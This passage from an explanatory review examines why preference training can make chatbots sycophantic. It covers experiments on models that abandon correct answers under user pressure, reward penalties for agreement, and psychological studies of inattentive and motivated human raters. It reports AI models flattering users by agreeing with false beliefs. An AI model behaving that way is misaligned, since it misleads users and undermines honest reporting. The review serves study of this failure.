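Preference training does not always make models more sycophantic. Yang and colleagues compared three open model families on three tests of sycophancy, and the preference stage raised the score in only 4 of the 9 comparisons. The average increase in those four was 4.2 percentage points. This is consistent with the formula, in which the same training lowers agreement when $B$ is negative. In the Tülu 3 family, for example, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure fell from 51% to 45% during the preference stage.

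Much of the habit comes from supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers. Yao and colleagues found that when a user objected without naming an alternative, models that had only been pretrained mostly kept their answers, while the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 gave way more readily than any later version. Reward played no part in that stage, but human preferences might still have had an indirect influence, because many of the example answers were written by stronger chatbots that had been through preference training. Yang and colleagues could not check whether this happened.

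An AI judge picked the winners in Tülu 3's preference data, so the fall from 51% to 45% reflects that judge's choices, not human preferences. These results therefore don't rule out bias in human raters.

OLMo 3, whose preference data were also made without human raters, is a harder case for the theory. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the model abandoned 12% of its correct answers under pressure before the preference stage and 32% after it. Pairs in which only one answer endorsed a user's false premise cannot explain the rise, because the endorsing answer was the winner in only 10.6% of them.

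The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In about half of the data, a large Qwen model wrote every winning answer and a very small one wrote every losing answer, and under pressure the large model caved 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on that half alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the winners and losers, the rate fell to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs made little difference, which suggests the signal is spread across many answers that don't look suspect, with only a little in each.

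This does not contradict the theorem, because Shapira and colleagues treat each prompt separately and let the reward take any value. A real model generalizes from one prompt to another, so a preference for the large model's answers on ordinary questions can also teach it the large model's other habits. A developer who fixed every mixed pair could therefore still train a sycophantic chatbot.

### A penalty for agreement

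If the labels are biased and collecting better ones is impractical, a developer can correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues looked for the model closest to the ordinary result of RLHF that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base model did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that ordinary training finds it if the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false belief:

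$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections. In the 60% example, $\lambda$ equals the reward gap, 0.41, and training leaves agreement at 30%. So the penalty cancels the sycophancy that optimisation would have added but doesn't reduce what was already in the base model. Working out $\lambda$ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers also derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts, which holds agreement down only on average.

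They did not test it. In the closest test, which is older, Papadatos and Freedman (2024, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*) trained a simple classifier to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted its score from the reward. They asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. With the plain reward, best-of-N made the feedback follow the user's taste more closely as $N$ grew. With the penalty, the feedback followed the user's taste less closely as $N$ grew. Because a poem has no correct verdict, this shows less about false beliefs.

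The penalty requires a detector that can recognise implied agreement. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, or the penalty will punish the chatbot for agreeing with users who are right. Even the AI grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built sometimes flagged inappropriate agreement where people saw none. Optimisation makes such errors worse, because a chatbot trained to avoid the penalty will drift towards whatever agreement the detector misses. Fein and colleagues found that simple linear corrections worked on biases about length and expressions of uncertainty but did not work well on sycophancy.

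Even an accurate penalty may move the problem elsewhere. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized long answers, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also became more confident and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. They prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a bias has gone or moved, and they recommend examining what the model writes after optimization. They also surveyed 30 published corrections for sycophancy and other biases, and found that none was reported in enough detail to tell whether the bias had gone or moved.

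## Inattention as the cause

A rater who knows that knuckle cracking is harmless can still pick the answer that blames it for arthritis if they don't think about whether it is true. Pennycook, Rand and their colleagues give an inattention explanation for false news that makes two separate claims. The judging claim is that people believe false headlines mainly because they think too little, rather than because they reason in favour of their own side. The sharing claim is that people share headlines they could have recognised as false because they are paying attention to something else. The two claims rest on different experiments and lead to different predictions about raters.

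### Judging with too little thought

In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) tested the judging claim with the cognitive reflection test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The researchers took a high score as a sign that someone tends to stop and check.

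In two studies, 3,446 workers on Mechanical Turk, one of the platforms where Anthropic recruited its raters, took the test and rated the accuracy of real headlines. Each person in the first study saw 15 true and 15 false headlines, of which a third favored Democrats, a third favored Republicans and a third had no political content. The second study used 12 true and 12 false headlines, all political.

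People who scored higher on the test tended to believe false headlines less, even when the headlines favoured their own side. Among people who preferred Hillary Clinton to Donald Trump, the correlation between test scores and belief in false pro-Democratic headlines was −0.25 in the first study and −0.20 in the second. Among those who preferred Trump, the correlation for false pro-Republican headlines was −0.08 in the first study, which could be chance, and −0.14 in the second. If people reason to defend their own side, as Kahan argues, these correlations should have been positive, because the best reasoners would be the most convinced by headlines that flatter their side. High scorers also had better truth discernment, measured as the gap between their ratings of true and false headlines, whichever side the headlines favoured.

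Participants were slightly better at telling true from false among headlines that suited their own side. *The Psychology of Fake News* (2021), a later review by Pennycook and Rand, pooled 14 studies and found the same thing. The gap in truth discernment between reflective and unreflective people was about twice as large as the gap between agreeable and disagreeable headlines.

Truth discernment is an awkward measure here, though, because it compares true and false headlines that both suit a person's side. A rater with a mixed pair has to compare a congenial falsehood with an uncongenial truth. People who find everything on their own side a bit more believable, true or false, can have excellent discernment and still favor the falsehood in a mixed pair. The pooled studies show a general lean toward one's own side, and reflection has much less to do with it than politics does. Pennycook and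 Rand argue that this lean may come from sincere differences in prior belief, but the psychologist Bertram Gawronski disputes that.

Thinking also helps much more with some headlines than with others. For every political headline, Pennycook and Rand calculated the correlation between test scores and belief, then compared it with how plausible a separate group had found the headline. The two measures were closely correlated, at 0.80 among Clinton supporters and 0.82 among Trump supporters. Reflective people were more sceptical of implausible headlines and, if anything, readier to believe plausible ones. This pattern did not change significantly with how well a headline suited the reader's politics.

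That result limits how much laziness can explain about raters. False headlines that spread online are often absurd, but it seems plausible that repeatedly cracking a joint would wear it down and cause arthritis. A rater who thinks about that claim without knowing the research could easily become more convinced. The same is true of the falsehoods in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, who picked the most persuasive version of each.

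The evidence is also correlational, and the test partly measures skill with numbers, although experiments that varied how much people deliberated support the same conclusion. Kahan suggested that asking people directly about accuracy may have made them more careful than usual, and Pennycook and Rand accept that possibility.

### Sharing without judging

In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed about 1,000 Americans the same 36 political headlines, half of them false. They randomly assigned each person to say either whether each headline was accurate or whether they would consider sharing it.

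People asked whether headlines were accurate said yes 55.9 percentage points more often for true headlines than for false ones, and only 10.1 points more often for headlines that fit their politics than for those that didn't. People asked whether they would consider sharing the headlines said yes 5.9 points more often for true ones and 19.3 points more often for ones that fit their politics. One false headline said that police had arrested over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. About 16% of Republicans called it accurate, but 51% said they would consider sharing it.

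This study's closest match to a mixed pair is the contrast between true headlines that suited the other side and false headlines that suited the reader's own side.

| Participants' answer | True, but suits the other side | False, but suits the reader's side |
|---|---|---|
| "Accurate" | 64% | 18% |
| "Would consider sharing" | 24% | 37% |

(The figures for true headlines follow from regression coefficients in the paper's supplement.) Changing the question reverses the order of the headlines. Participants judged headlines one at a time, so the table doesn't show which they would have chosen from a pair. But it does show that people can favour a congenial falsehood over an uncongenial truth without believing the falsehood.

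Asked how important it was to share only accurate news, participants most often answered "extremely important". Perhaps they cared less than they said, or perhaps they cared and didn't think of it. The researchers wrote a model to separate these possibilities. The value a person sees in sharing a headline is

$$U = -a_F\,\beta_F F + a_P\,\beta_P P + a_H\,\beta_H H$$

where $F$ is how false the headline seems, $P$ is how well it suits the person's politics and $H$ is how funny it is. Each $\beta$ measures how much the person cares about that quality. Each $a$ is 1 if the person has the quality in mind and 0 if not, and people can keep only two of the three in mind at once. Someone with a large $\beta_F$ will still share a falsehood if $a_F$ happens to be 0 at that moment.

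In the experiments, asking people whether a single unrelated headline was accurate made them less willing to share false ones. This reminder would have changed nothing if people cared little about accuracy. The researchers assumed that it changed attention but not preferences, which let them measure the two separately. By their estimates, participants cared about accuracy at least as much as about politics, but considered it in only about 40% of decisions in one experiment and 60% in another.

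Those percentages depend on how the model treats attention. In the supplement, the researchers also tried a version in which people attend more to what they care about. It fitted the data equally well but estimated that people considered accuracy in 7% of decisions in the first experiment and 61% in the second. So people often failed to consider accuracy, but the data do not establish how often.

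A further experiment separated the causes more directly. One group rated each headline's accuracy just before saying whether they would share it, and a control group answered only the sharing question. The first group shared fewer false headlines, and Pennycook and colleagues attributed the difference, 51% of the control group's sharing of false headlines, to inattention. They classed another 33% as confusion, because people shared those headlines after rating them accurate. They classed the remaining 16% as a preference for sharing the headlines anyway, because people had just rated them inaccurate.

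The researchers thought of this analysis after running the experiment, and the inattention share could plausibly lie between 38% and 62%. The confusion share also combines two of the disputed causes, because a person can rate a false headline as accurate through honest error or through motivated belief. Someone who has just said that a headline is false may also decide not to share it to avoid looking inconsistent, which the method would count as inattention.

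### What raters have on their minds

The questions "Which answer is better?" and "Would you share this?" don't prompt people to consider accuracy, so they have to think of it themselves. A rater may be thinking about whether the answer is clear, friendly, complete or too long. If people can keep only a couple of qualities in mind at once, raters will sometimes overlook accuracy, even if they would say it matters most.

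The comparison is far from perfect, because people on social media think about how their followers will react, whereas a paid rater has no audience. Raters have also agreed to evaluate something, and their instructions may mention truth, as Anthropic's longer ones did. Most importantly, a headline appears alone, but the two answers in a mixed pair contradict each other on the same screen. A rater who reads that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and then that it doesn't, has an obvious reason to wonder which is right.

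Inattention to truth is therefore probably less common among paid raters than among people scrolling through headlines. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who choose what to vote on and what standard to use, may fall in between.

### The rater's choice as a weighted sum

The limited-attention model needs only small changes to describe a rater. Let $d$ again be the gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, this time between how one rater values the agreeing answer and the correction. A positive $d$ means that the rater will probably pick the agreeing answer. For a mixed pair,

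$$d = -a\,w_1\,\text{truth} + w_2\,\text{tone} + w_3\,\text{fluency} + w_4\,\text{agreement}$$

Truth is how much truer the correction would seem if the rater thought about it. The other three terms are how much warmer, more fluent and more agreeable the agreeing answer is. Each $w$ is how much the rater cares about that quality, and $a$ is the rater's attention to truth, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Pennycook and colleagues allow only 0 or 1, but a rater may well pay partial attention to truth.

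Inattention's only effect is to lower $a$. Even when $a$ is 0, $d$ is positive only if the last three terms together favour the agreeing answer.

Suppose a rater picks the correction 80% of the time when fully attentive ($d = -1.39$), but picks the agreeing answer 70% of the time when ignoring truth ($d = +0.85$). Tone, fluency and agreement together then add 0.85 to $d$, and truth at full attention subtracts 2.23. The rater becomes more likely to pick the agreeing answer when $a$ falls below $0.85/2.23$, or about 0.38, so a slightly distracted rater will still tend to pick the correction.

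### When inattention lets the falsehood win

The same calculation works for a group in which some raters attend to truth fully and others ignore it. Take attentive raters who pick the correction 80% of the time, and let $q$ be the share of raters who are inattentive. If the inattentive ones toss a coin, the falsehood wins

$$0.2\,(1-q) + 0.5\,q = 0.2 + 0.3\,q$$

of the time. This stays below one half unless every single rater is inattentive, and even then it's a tie. Random inattention makes the labels noisier without changing which answer they favour.

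Training still works fairly well with that kind of noise. If half the raters choose at random, the correction wins 65% of mixed pairs instead of 80%. In the earlier worked example, training at strength 5 would still reduce the model's agreement from 30% to about 2%.

Now suppose that the inattentive raters pick the agreeing answer 70% of the time, because it is warmer or sounds surer. The falsehood wins $0.2 + 0.5\,q$ of the time, which passes one half once $q$ is above 60%. More generally, if attentive raters pick the falsehood with probability $e$, below one half, and inattentive raters pick it with probability $s$, above one half, the falsehood wins when

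$$q > \frac{0.5 - e}{s - e}$$

| Inattentive raters pick the falsehood | Share who must be inattentive if attentive raters err 20% of the time | Share if attentive raters err 35% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin toss) | never enough | never enough |
| 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 70% | 60% | 43% |
| 80% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 43% | 27% |

The result is the same whether 60% of raters always ignore truth or every rater ignores it in 60% of comparisons and attends to it in the rest.

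The 20% error rate is about right when raters' beliefs aren't involved. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers took pairs of long factual answers and planted one to three mistakes in one of them, such as a wrong name or date, while trying to keep the style unchanged. Human raters judged 18% of the comparisons to be ties and chose the correct answer in 77% of the rest. They had little reason to want the planted mistakes to be true, so the error rate could be higher for falsehoods that raters would like to believe.

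If attentive raters choose the agreeing answer 20% of the time and inattentive raters choose it 70% of the time, 76% of choices would have to be inattentive to produce the 58% win rate of flagged answers in HH-RLHF, and 70% to produce the 55% in Chatbot Arena. Those shares fall quickly if inattentive raters favor the agreeing answer more strongly or attentive raters make more mistakes. If inattentive raters choose it 90% of the time, the HH-RLHF figure requires only 54%. Inattention could therefore produce the observed bias, but only if inattentive raters strongly favor the agreeing answer, a large share of choices are inattentive, or another cause contributes.

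### Confident wording and missed errors

Confident wording is the best-studied cue that inattentive raters might rely on. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers evaluate summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models of the time. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a different group marked whether each text contained particular kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

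In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively. They checked 300 examples for each kind of error and compared their counts with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers underestimated the share of texts with a factual error by 5 percentage points for cautious texts, 16 for ordinary ones and 22 for assertive ones. Texts rated as more assertive also received higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may simply seem more assertive.

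Assertive wording misled the crowdworkers even though they were answering a direct question about factual errors and should have had truth in mind. This complicates the inattention account, although assertive wording looks like the sort of cue that account needs. In the weighted sum, an assertive style adds to the fluency term and also reduces the truth term's penalty, because the falsehood seems truer. A rater who paid full attention to truth would therefore still be too easy on a confident falsehood.

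The finding supports the claim about judging more than the claim about sharing. Checking a fact takes effort, and people who skip it rely on how sure the writer sounds. But raters who don't know enough to check a claim would do much the same, since they have little else to judge it by.

Ordinary carelessness explains less of why raters reward falsehoods. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer written for a different prompt, and the crowdworkers rated it lower than the proper answer more than 97% of the time. But noticing that an answer doesn't match its prompt is much easier than noticing a wrong date in a fluent paragraph. The crowdworkers also agreed with each other much less on factual errors than on refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

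Crowdworkers also marked the swapped answers as less factual, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form a quick overall impression, which then influences how they judge each kind of error. If so, a warm opening that pleases the rater could make the rest of the answer seem truer.

### Style and structure in newer studies

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) provides more recent evidence, from a rather different task, that presentation sways overall preferences. Participants compared an AI system's annotations of ableist language with a human annotator's. When they judged the annotations sentence by sentence, they agreed with the AI and the human equally often, about 72% of the time. When asked which set they preferred overall, 44% chose the AI's and 23% the human's. The researchers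 think the AI's style and structure made the difference, though they did not test this by varying style. What counts as ableist is also partly a matter of opinion, so the study provides little evidence about factual errors.

Inattentive raters may also use length as a shortcut, but a longer answer may really be better. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of judging legal work, notes that good legal answers often need room for edge cases and detail. To separate length from quality, the researchers regenerated the weaker answer in each pair to reverse which answer was longer, then had returning annotators judge 300 of these reversed comparisons.

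For mixed pairs, a preference for length might favor the true answer. Agreeing that cracking your knuckles wears out the joints takes one sentence, while explaining where the sound comes from and what research has found takes several. A stylistic bias produces sycophancy only if agreeable answers tend to have the preferred style. Confidence may be such a style, because chatbots often hedge when they contradict a user and have no need to when they agree. None of these studies measured whether the agreeable answers in mixed pairs were more confident. Style probably doesn't fully explain the preference for agreement, since the 2023 regression controlled for several stylistic features and matching the user's views still made an answer more likely to win.

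### Agreement as a cue in itself

Perhaps an inattentive rater needs no cue other than agreement. A glance at the first line is enough to see whether an answer goes along with the prompt, while checking whether it is true takes knowledge or research. In many ordinary requests, the answer that goes along with the prompt is also the better one.

Raters' reading habits make inattention a more plausible cause. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 300 online workers read 1,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Three workers read each comparison and decided which answer was more helpful. All the text was blurred until they moved the mouse over it.

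Workers often made up their minds before finishing. They rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they later rejected. They read a slightly larger share of the prompt than of the answers. They most often reread the answer they eventually chose, which looks more like confirming a choice than testing it.

A worker who reads the knuckle prompt this way would see that one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't, because the user's belief is in the prompt and each answer's attitude to it is probably in the opening sentence. The worker might never reach the studies of habitual knuckle crackers, which should settle the matter but come later, where workers skip the most.

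The recordings can't confirm this explanation, because de Langis and colleagues did not separate true answers from false ones, and skipping the end of a bad answer may be sensible. They also found no difference in text coverage between pairs of workers who agreed and pairs who disagreed, and they concluded that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality. But agreement between raters is a poor test for this problem, because raters who skip the same evidence and follow the same cue will agree and all be wrong.

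An inattentive preference for agreement would harm training more than an inattentive preference for a confident style. A reward model that learned to favour confidence would reward confident corrections as well as confident falsehoods, and a developer could use this by making corrections sound surer. But if the model learned to favour agreement, it would have learned sycophancy directly, even though the raters had no stake in whether the user was right.

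### What would count against inattention

The weighted sum suggests one way to test whether raters attend to truth, and existing data allow a partial test. Truth should count against agreement when the user's claim is invalid, and count for little either way when the claim is contested. If raters attend to truth, their preference for the more agreeable answer should be weaker on invalid claims than on contested ones, whereas if they ignore truth completely, it should be the same on both.

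In HH-RLHF, the margin for claims about morals and other people was much smaller on invalid claims than on contested ones, so those raters gave truth some weight. In Chatbot Arena, the margin was slightly larger on invalid claims. If voters ignored truth, the margin should be the same for both, and with so few comparisons the small rise may be noise. A real rise would be a problem for the inattention account, because whether the user is right should make no difference to voters who ignore truth. Either the other cues would have to be stronger on invalid claims, or voters would have to prefer the falsehood for some other reason.

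The same problem appears among the US raters in Community Alignment, who favoured agreement more on invalid factual claims than on valid ones, though the data are limited. The evidence on stakes is also inconclusive. If high stakes make people pay attention, the preference for agreement should fall as the stakes rise, and it did in HH-RLHF but not in Chatbot Arena.

New experiments could give more decisive evidence by using the method of *JudgmentBench* to rewrite both answers in a mixed pair so that the correction is warmer and more confident than the falsehood. If raters follow style without thinking about truth, they should then choose the correction. If they still choose the falsehood, style can't be the cue, and the remaining explanations are that they are responding to agreement itself or that they believe the falsehood.

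Another experiment would show the same pair of responses to raters who hold opposite beliefs about the claim. Raters who ignore truth and go by tone, or by agreement with the prompt, have no reason to choose differently because of their beliefs. A large difference between the choices of believers and disbelievers would mean that they were judging the content, whether honestly or because they wanted a particular conclusion.

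Researchers could also give raters the cognitive reflection test, which takes only a few minutes. If raters pick agreeable falsehoods because they don't stop to think, high scorers should pick fewer of them, at least when a moment's thought would expose the falsehood. If high scorers picked more of them than other raters with the same knowledge, inattention would be a poor explanation, and Kahan's explanation, motivated reasoning, would be much more plausible.

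## Motivated belief as the cause

Motivated belief occurs when a rater's wish for a conclusion affects how they judge the evidence. It is a form of what psychologists call motivated reasoning. The standard account is Ziva Kunda's 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, which Kahan and many other researchers have built on.

### How a wish changes a judgment

Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People can have both goals at once, as Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) explain in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, and psychologists usually speak of motivated reasoning only when the directional goal is stronger and shifts the conclusion toward the answer the person wants.

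In Kunda's account, people try to be reasonable even when they want a particular conclusion, and they reach it only if they can build a case for it that seems sound. This is easier than usual for a rater looking at a mixed pair, because the answer that agrees with the rater is already such a case.

People build a case for what they want to believe partly by searching for evidence on one side. A parent who has always told the children to stop cracking their knuckles may remember an aunt with stiff fingers and forget an uncle who cracked his for sixty years without trouble. Even without looking anything up, raters can search their memories this way, and they can look harder for good points in one answer than in the other.

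People also examine unwelcome evidence more critically. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave two invented studies to 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. One study suggested that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Students on each side found the study that supported their own view more convincing and criticized the other. The quality of the methods can't explain this, because each method supported deterrence for some students and counted against it for others.

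Finally, people need less evidence to accept a conclusion they welcome. Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this in 1992 with a saliva test for a made-up enzyme deficiency. The test strip never changed colour. Students who believed that an unchanged strip meant bad news waited longer before accepting the result, and repeated the test more often, than students who believed it meant good news. A rater might likewise accept the wear-and-tear story after one plausible sentence, but want to know how many knuckle crackers the researchers examined, and for how long, before accepting the correction.

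### What a rater might want to be true

Most raters probably don't care much about claims about knuckles. Kunda thought that any wish about the outcome could bias reasoning, including a wish to save effort or to go on enjoying something. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy. Psychologists still disagree about whether such wishes are enough. Some argue that the news bothers this person only because being a coffee drinker is part of their identity, and that a belief distorts reasoning more the closer it is to someone's identity.

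If motivated belief depends on identity, it should be weak in much independent labelling, where the rater has never met the user and has no stake in the claim. It should be stronger when the topic is political or concerns the rater's own life, and in author-coupled labelling, where rewarding the correction means admitting a mistake.

In the weighted sum for a rater's choice, inattention lowers $a$, the rater's attention to truth, while motivated belief changes the truth term. For the rater in the earlier example, truth at full attention subtracts 2.23 from $d$, while tone, fluency and agreement add 0.85. If wishful reading removes more than about 62% of the correction's apparent advantage in truth, this rater will tend to pick the falsehood even at full attention.

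If a rater wants the falsehood to be true so strongly that it seems truer than the correction, paying attention to truth makes the rater more likely to pick it. Suppose the rater's judgment of truth, at full attention, now adds 0.5 to $d$. The rater then picks the falsehood 70% of the time when ignoring truth and 79% of the time when thinking about it. Inattention alone can't produce this increase in a rater who can tell which answer is right.

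### Kahan's claim about skilled reasoners

In Kahan's version of the theory, people read evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group, which Kahan and colleagues call identity-protective cognition. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) points out that an ordinary person loses nothing by being wrong about gun laws, because one person's opinion doesn't change the crime rate. But someone whose opinion seems wrong to their friends and neighbours could lose their trust, or even a job, so reading evidence this way serves that person's own interests. Kahan and colleagues add that the conditions for it are rare, since very few facts ever become signs of group membership.

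If the theory is right, partisans with strong reasoning skills should disagree with each other more than partisans with weak ones. If people instead disagree because they reason too little, more skilled partisans should disagree less.

To test this, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of invented results and asked what it showed. In one version, the results came from cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns:

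| | Crime went up | Crime went down |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime went up in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (75%) and in 107 of the 128 cities without one (84%), so the cities with a ban did better. A reader who looks only at the counts may conclude that the ban made crime worse, because 223 is much bigger than 75, the number of cities with a ban where crime did not go up, and also bigger than 107. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* uses the same numbers to explain that the reader has to compare fractions, since more cities had a ban in the first place.

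Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which made the opposite answer correct. Two more versions used the numbers to show whether a skin cream made a rash better or worse, a nonpolitical subject. Each person saw one of the four versions. The researchers also used nine word problems to measure numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it.

Most people (59%) got the task wrong. When the data were about the skin cream, more numerate people did better and politics made no difference. When the data were about the gun ban, numeracy helped mainly if the right answer suited the person's politics. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that among people who solved three of the nine word problems, those whose politics fitted the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics fitted the wrong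 one. Among people who solved seven, the gap was 45 points.

Kahan and colleagues think that skilled people did the division only when the quick answer was unwelcome. When they liked the quick answer, they stopped there, as less skilled people did. This makes motivated belief harder to tell apart from inattention. A rater who skims the agreeing answer about knuckles and accepts it looks careless, but might have read on if the first impression had been disagreeable. If raters' carelessness depended on what they wanted to hear, that would be evidence of a motive.

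### The replications

The whole argument about skill depended on the difference between 25 and 45 points, which was not very secure. The margin of error on that 20-point difference was 16 points either way. Only about a tenth of the participants solved seven or more of the word problems, and they were split among the four versions.

Later researchers mostly failed to find the motivated numeracy effect. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found motivated reasoning, but it did not increase with numeracy. Kahan and Peters replied in *Rumors of the "Non-Replication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" are Greatly Exaggerated* (2017) that the study was too small to detect the effect, and reported a successful replication of their own. Kahan also argued that small samples of easily recruited volunteers did not represent ordinary Americans well enough.

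In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) designed a test to meet those objections. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel representing the US population, after one of the original researchers had agreed that the panel was representative enough. Each person answered a question that used Kahan's numbers and was about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

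People gave the correct answer 9.3 percentage points more often when it suited their politics. But numeracy helped just as much when the correct answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, politics shifted the answers of people with below-average numeracy by about 19 points and those of people with above-average numeracy by about 2, though the difference between these groups could be due to chance.

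Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team that had replicated the numeracy effect before them, in Australia, six that had failed to, and three that had mixed results. In one of the failed replications, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics. They found no numeracy effect, and also no sign that Democrats and Republicans read the numbers differently.

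Surveys of what people believe, as opposed to how they read a table, mostly give similar results. In *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021) asked people about 21 false claims circulating early in the pandemic and tested their reasoning, numeracy and knowledge of science. In all three countries and on both sides of politics, people with higher scores held fewer misconceptions. The results slightly supported Kahan's theory, because in the United States higher scores were associated with somewhat greater polarization in December 2020, though not in March.

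The claim that skill makes bias worse looks wrong, or at least far from general, but the bias itself has held up better. Stagnaro and colleagues also asked what people already believed about the facts, since a person may doubt a table only because they expected a different result. Controlling for those expectations reduced the effect of politics only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Something besides prior belief therefore seems to contribute, and wanting a particular answer to be true is a good candidate.

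### How much bias a wish of that size could cause

An effect of 9.3 points is too small to make raters prefer falsehoods on easy questions. The effect is the gap between welcome and unwelcome right answers, so an unwelcome right answer loses roughly half of that compared with a neutral one. Raters who would otherwise pick the correction 80% of the time would still pick it about 75% of the time when it is unwelcome.

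On hard questions the same wish matters more. If raters would otherwise be guessing, the falsehood wins about 55% of the time, which happens to be the rate at which answers flagged for inappropriate agreement won in Chatbot Arena. The comparison is rough because it borrows a figure from American politics. A wish about knuckles is presumably weaker, and a wish about who was to blame in your own divorce could be much stronger. Still, the comparison suggests that motivated belief makes falsehoods win only when raters also don't know the answer.

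Two experiments by Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, support this. Participants read a table of the same kind about whether Muslim prayer rooms increased support for Islamic extremism in German towns. They read it more accurately when the answer suited their ideology. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced this bias only slightly. Putting the percentages in the table, so that nobody had to calculate them, reduced it substantially and made people much more willing to accept an answer they disliked.

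The result doesn't prove that a wish caused the original bias. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that people who find a calculation too much trouble may fall back on what they already believe, which wouldn't require a wish. Some philosophers have a similar worry about Kahan's experiment, and *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* questions whether a motive is needed to explain the evidence.

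### Believing, professing and enjoying

Kahan defines motivated reasoning as an unconscious process. This definition excludes a rater who knows the agreeing answer is false but picks it anyway, either to support their side or because it is pleasant to read. Such a rater could produce the same label as one who is unconsciously biased.

People sometimes give an answer they know is wrong out of loyalty, which political scientists call expressive responding or partisan cheerleading. It can happen even in a simple choice between two things on a screen. Shortly after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which crowd was larger. Obama's plainly was. *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018) reports that about 15% of Trump voters picked the Trump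 photograph, compared with about 2% of Clinton voters. Few of those Trump voters are likely to have misjudged the crowds. They probably recognised the photographs and picked Trump's to show their support for him.

Paying people for correct answers is a more general test. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions whose answers flatter one party or the other, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers closed more than half of the gap between the parties. When the researchers also paid for "don't know" answers, about 80% of the gap disappeared. So much of the apparent disagreement was either cheerleading or guessing in favour of one's own party.

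Payment doesn't completely settle the matter, because it may also make people think harder, so some of those who changed their answers may not have known the truth beforehand. Some false beliefs also seem to be sincere. In *Telling the Truth About Believing the Lies?* (2018), Adam Berinsky tried several ways of discouraging expressive answers, but they hardly changed how many Republicans said that Obama was a Muslim.

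A rater's label can still be cheerleading even though it is usually anonymous, since the survey answers were anonymous too. A Chatbot Arena visitor who asks two models about a politician they hate may well vote for the nastier answer without believing every word of it. This explanation covers politics and perhaps sport, but not most everyday misconceptions, such as those about arthritis, where people have no side to cheer for.

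Enjoyment can explain more cases than motivated belief can. A user who suspects that their business plan is weak can still click thumbs-up on an answer that praises it. This user's judgment of the facts is sound, and they clicked thumbs-up because they were asked what they liked.

| Why the rater picks the agreeing answer | Which answer the rater thinks is true | Likely effect of paying for the true answer |
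|---|---|---|
| Motivated belief | The agreeing one | Small, unless the money makes the rater check harder |
| Loyalty to a group | The correction | The rater switches |
| Enjoyment of agreement | The correction | The rater switches |

A reward model gets the same record whether a rater knows an agreeable answer is false or has come to believe it. The difference matters in practice to developers because only the rater who knows the truth can report it if asked the right question.

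### Agreeable advice about personal conflicts

Researchers have recently run several large experiments on why people like agreeable chatbots. Some of these experiments measured both what people liked and what they believed afterwards, which helps separate belief from enjoyment.

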